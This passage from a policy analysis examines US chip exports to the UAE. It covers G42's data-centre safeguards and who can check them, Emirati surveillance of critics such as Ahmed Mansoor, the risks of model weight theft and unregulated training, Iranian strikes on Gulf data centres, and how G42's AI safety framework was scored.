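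To justify easing the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership, Emirati support in the war with Iran, and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. The first two are reasons to reward an ally but have little bearing on whether its data centres are secure. The third is relevant, and the rule adds that the UAE runs its own export control system and works closely with American officials, but the announcement describes no new safeguard. According to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, went further, arguing that the change would strengthen AI security and calling some of the commentary on it inaccurate.

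Supporters of the UAE can also point to the events of 2023 and 2024 as an argument for engagement, since the threat of losing chips clearly influenced G42. Soon after the divestment, the Washington Institute's analysis credited American officials with raising specific concerns about a specific company and getting results. But it also warned that divestment alone would not settle American concerns, and it called for continuous monitoring. The analysis therefore supports a bargain in which Washington keeps monitoring, and critics say the July rule weakened that monitoring.

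The April deadline preserves some of that leverage. A company that wants hundreds of thousands more chips has a strong reason not to be caught selling a few thousand to China. G42 itself is therefore fairly unlikely to smuggle chips deliberately, though a customer or an employee would have less to lose.

### Who can check G42's safeguards

G42 responds to fears of diversion with its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, staffing and computer controls for data centres that hold American chips. G42 says these include restricted access, personnel screening, constant logging and the separation of sensitive systems. Semafor reports that the company also bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites, uses only hardware from Western countries, and keeps the computing equipment separate from cameras and cooling systems that an attacker might exploit. Sensors track how much computing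 power customers use so that staff can spot anyone training an unusually large model.

On paper these controls cover all three kinds of diversion. They also depend heavily on G42, whose own staff screen the customers and read the logs. Several outsiders have some ability to check:

- Microsoft has the right to audit how G42 uses its technology, according to TNW, though it is also an investor in the company.
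- Unnamed third parties validate the controls, as Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, promised.
- The American and Emirati governments exercise "active oversight", according to the same statement, but Tahnoun holds senior posts in both the Emirati government and G42.

In February 2026, G42 announced a further check, which it calls a Common Operating Picture. The system would show American officials where the chips are and who is using them. It would also use cryptography to track every token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. This could reveal an unauthorised account or a chip that had moved, but not, by itself, that an approved customer was acting for a Chinese company.

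Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House hearing that the system "could allow" American policymakers total transparency (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). He also described it as voluntary. In April, the State Department was still saying that G42 and its partners were exploring the system (Bloomberg, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). The UAE Embassy has since called it a pilot.

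The same State Department statement described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational, and The National (2026) reported that both governments regard it as a gold standard. Their endorsement carries some weight, since American officials have presumably seen more than the public has. But both governments want the partnership to succeed, and their endorsement does not provide the evidence that an audit report would. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the security requirements that G42 had to meet for its November approval, which would have let outside experts judge whether the requirements were strict enough. The July rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or make G42's permission depend on it.

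### Whether any chips have been diverted

No one appears to have shown publicly that chips went from an approved Emirati site to China, or that a Chinese company improperly rented chips at such a site. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite no case, and the Carnegie scholars write only that the July rule may make Chinese access easier. Helberg said in February that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

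This record is mildly reassuring about smuggling, which tends to leave evidence such as shipping documents, missing servers and witnesses willing to talk. But it covers only a short time, because the first chips under the 2025 agreements had arrived only by May 2026. It is much less reassuring about remote access, because most of the evidence would be in G42's own logs. American officials could check for such access by comparing a sample of G42's customers with company ownership records, but it is unclear whether they have.

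## Surveillance, human rights and the safety of large AI data centres in Abu Dhabi

Even if every American chip stays with an approved user in the UAE, the Emirati state could use AI against its critics. People who fear this mostly cite spying that took place years before the council existed, some of it allegedly by companies that two council members ran.

### ToTok, DarkMatter and Ahmed Mansoor

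Millions of people had downloaded the messaging app ToTok by late 2019. It offered video calls and text chat, and residents of the United Arab Emirates had good reason to install it because the country restricted WhatsApp and Skype. That December, The New York Times reported in *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* that the app was a spying tool, based on its own investigation and on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment.

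Outsiders can't read the assessment, but the Times also did a technical analysis and interviews. The New Arab's *Popular new messaging app ToTok exposed as 'Emirati spy tool'* reports that these showed Breej Holding, the company behind the app, was almost certainly affiliated with DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi hacking and intelligence firm that the FBI was investigating. They also linked ToTok to Pax AI, a data-mining company in the same building as the Emirati signals intelligence agency. ToTok's developers denied the report, and Google and Apple removed the app from their stores. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *Emirati messaging app ToTok revealed to be spying tool* includes DarkMatter's reply to the allegation that it had made the app.

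Faisal Al Bannai, a council member from the start, founded and led DarkMatter. Peng Xiao ran Pegasus, once a division of DarkMatter, before he took over G42, which reportedly developed ToTok. Tahnoun's adopted son was reportedly the sole director of Breej. Al Bannai's link is the most serious of these because the head of a company is responsible for its main business, whereas a relative's directorship doesn't show who gave the orders.

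Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender, is the best-documented target of Emirati spying. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had tried to infect his phone with spyware sold to governments, and judged that the UAE was probably behind it. In January 2019 Reuters reported that a team of former American intelligence staff had spied on Mansoor and other critics for the UAE, and that the team had moved under the company DarkMatter in 2016. In 2021 three Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking work for an Emirati company, which news reports identified as DarkMatter.

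Al Bannai told the Associated Press in 2018 that DarkMatter did no hacking. After the Reuters investigation, an Emirati minister, Anwar Gargash, said that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but did not target American citizens or friendly countries. He left open whether it targeted Emiratis. Technical researchers, journalists and American prosecutors all found evidence of Emirati hacking, so the state almost certainly spied on critics, and DarkMatter very probably helped. How much Al Bannai knew about individual targets is not public.

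### What human rights groups say

The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017 and have held him ever since. He is now serving a 15-year sentence from a mass trial, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists him among the defendants whose convictions were upheld on appeal. In 2013, courts had already convicted most of those tried on similar or identical grounds. Human Rights Watch has ties to Mansoor, who sits on one of its advisory committees, but Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* also reports that the appeal court upheld dozens of convictions despite fair trial violations, and that government opponents faced enforced disappearance.

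In these cases both groups are criticising the state's courts and security services, and an unfair trial doesn't require AI. But the trials are relevant to AI because they show what can happen to critics once the state has identified them, so any tool that helps it find more critics is dangerous.

Groups that write about technology cover subjects closer to the council's work. ECDHR's *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* argues that AI policing systems in the Gulf operate without independent audits or any procedure for challenging their errors, though its main example is NEOM, a planned Saudi city. SMEX, a digital rights group, describes G42 as a company involved in surveillance, healthcare and data infrastructure, without accusing it of a particular abuse. None of these groups appears to have accused the council by name.

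### Would more compute mean more surveillance?

The argument about misuse starts from the state's record of spying on its critics. The country's national security adviser now directs AI policy in Abu Dhabi, and the council he chairs is promoting a very large increase in compute. The campus threatens those critics if more compute lets the state do more to them and outside checks are too weak to stop it.

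The spying is well documented and Tahnoun's official positions are public. The claim about compute is weaker than it looks, because ToTok and the hacking of dissidents both came before the campus and neither needed computing power on that scale.

By a rough calculation, even mass surveillance requires little compute. If each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents talks on the phone for an hour a day, and one modern chip can transcribe 500 hours of speech in an hour, about 900 chips could transcribe every call in the country. That is under 3% of the 35,000 chips that the US approved for G42 in November 2025. Transcribing the calls of 10,000 suspected dissidents would take a single chip. Analysing video from every street camera would take much more compute, but still far less than five gigawatts.

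Better models probably matter more for surveillance than extra chips. A security service that collects millions of messages has traditionally needed people to read them, but a language model can do much of that reading. The service could run a freely downloadable model on a few of its own machines, and since July 2026 UAE government agencies have been able to import advanced chips without an American licence. Cancelling the campus would therefore do little to protect Emirati dissidents.

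Large amounts of compute would help the state more if it wanted to train a leading model of its own, free of another company's usage rules, or to run thousands of hacking agents at once. Both dangers are real, but they threaten foreign governments and companies at least as much as people like Mansoor.

The claim that outside checks are weak is better supported. The conditions American officials have described for G42's chips mostly concern China and physical security. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall* argues that the Biden administration gave human rights some weight in its thinking about AI exports, though it put keeping technology from China first, and that Trump appears to be overturning that approach.

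American cloud companies can refuse to serve a customer. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian and its partners revealed that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This is a useful precedent, but it also shows that mass surveillance can run on ordinary cloud services. Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the project, and anyone who tried to expose a similar one from inside the UAE would risk prison.

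### How much of the campus exists

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a five-gigawatt data centre campus. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Very little of the campus is finished, but Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

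| Part of the project | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Due in 2026; no public report that it is running |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction since 2025, at a planned cost of $30 billion |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | Officials will probably spread it over several sites |

In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. A press release of 17 November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), gave the same date. Even if this capacity starts on time, it will be 4% of the planned total.

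OpenAI's role as the main customer is also uncertain. Officials had boasted that it would be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the campus, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

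### Stolen models and training out of sight

A company that serves an AI model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi normally has to copy the model's weights onto servers there. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed five levels of security for weights, with the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. A data centre abroad is harder to protect at that level because the host government controls the police, the electricity supply and the law that applies to staff.

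G42's security controls guard mainly against outsiders. They offer much less protection if the Emirati state wants a copy of an AI model, because Tahnoun chairs G42. Encryption that the model's owner controls would help more. There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to steal a model, and it would lose a great deal if an American company caught it trying.

The state or G42 could also train a powerful model that no foreign regulator examines. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If each of G42's 35,000 approved chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and achieves a third of that in practice, together they would reach the threshold in about 40 days. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety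 Frameworks*). But California would have little power over a model that G42 trained in Abu Dhabi for Emirati agencies.

This worry would therefore apply even to the chips that the US has already approved, whether or not the campus reaches five gigawatts. But G42 would need researchers and data as well as compute, and it is unclear whether it wants to compete with the leading American labs or mainly to rent out capacity and sell services built on their models.

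Supporters of the campus usually reply that American companies will operate most of it, since the preliminary plan gave G42 only a fifth of the chips. This is a good answer to the fear of secret training, because Microsoft or Oracle would notice if someone else were using tens of thousands of its chips. It only partly addresses the risk of theft, since the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi.

American companies that came to depend on the campus would also have reason to avoid offending Abu Dhabi. A lab with a fifth of a five-gigawatt campus would have a gigawatt of capacity there that it could not quickly move. For now, the UAE probably depends more on the United States than the reverse, because it needs American chips. The UAE has also tied much of its money to the relationship through a March 2025 investment framework, which the New Lines Institute (2026) values at $1.4 trillion.

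### Iranian attacks

Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf in March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it. The attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). More than six months later, a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, The Wall Street Journal reported, and Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions.

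Stargate UAE may be a target too. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war.

Sources differ on why Iran attacked the data centres. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making them serve its military as well as civilians. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider Iranian strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic damage, which also included attacks on refineries and tourist attractions. If CNN is right, keeping military work off the campus would not make it safe.

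Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the project, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

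Spreading out the servers would limit the damage from any one missile, but it would make oversight harder. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and a government would be very unlikely to let them into a mountain bunker that holds military data. The move could also weaken the council's role, since the mountains that Reuters mentions are in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, and the council is a body of Abu Dhabi alone.

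### Could refusal push the UAE towards China?

OpenAI has defended Stargate UAE as a way to counter Chinese influence. Without American chips, the UAE might buy Chinese ones, and Washington would then have less influence over how the UAE used them. G42's break with Huawei makes this argument somewhat more plausible, but the argument supports selling chips with conditions much more strongly than selling them without any.

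It is also weaker for surveillance than for compute. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* cites Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who said that Chinese AI systems already used in Emirati surveillance would remain for years. If he is right, the deal adds American compute without removing the Chinese tools that most worry dissidents.

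### G42's safety commitments

G42 has promised more on AI safety than many people would expect. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the following February it published a safety framework written with help from two outside organisations, SaferAI and METR (G42, 2025). The framework sets thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and defines four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft of the model's weights.

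Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Area | G42 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |

G42 did best on governance, and scored higher than any other company for promising annual external audits. The result deserves some caution because, as the study discloses, SaferAI had helped to write the document it was marking. The study also scores companies' promises, not their actions. It suggests that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, which could well apply to G42.

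The promised audits are the best test of this. In October 2025, eight months after the framework came out, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still promised that "we will conduct annual external governance audits". No results appear to have been published since. An auditor may have done the work privately, but outsiders can't rely on an unpublished audit as a check.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that a board of four G42 officials oversees the company's framework. The board can investigate breaches and refer serious ones to G42's executives. This may work when an engineer skips a safety test, but four employees are poorly placed to overrule Tahnoun.

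The framework also does little to address the fear of surveillance. Its thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions. It applies to G42's own models, so it would not restrict a security agency that rented chips and ran someone else's models. A separate G42 policy treats law enforcement as a high-risk use, and an internal committee must approve sensitive projects. But G42 can grant exceptions to that policy. Its report also says that the UAE's AI ministry is responsible for overseeing AI, so the Emirati government would oversee any work G42 did for it.
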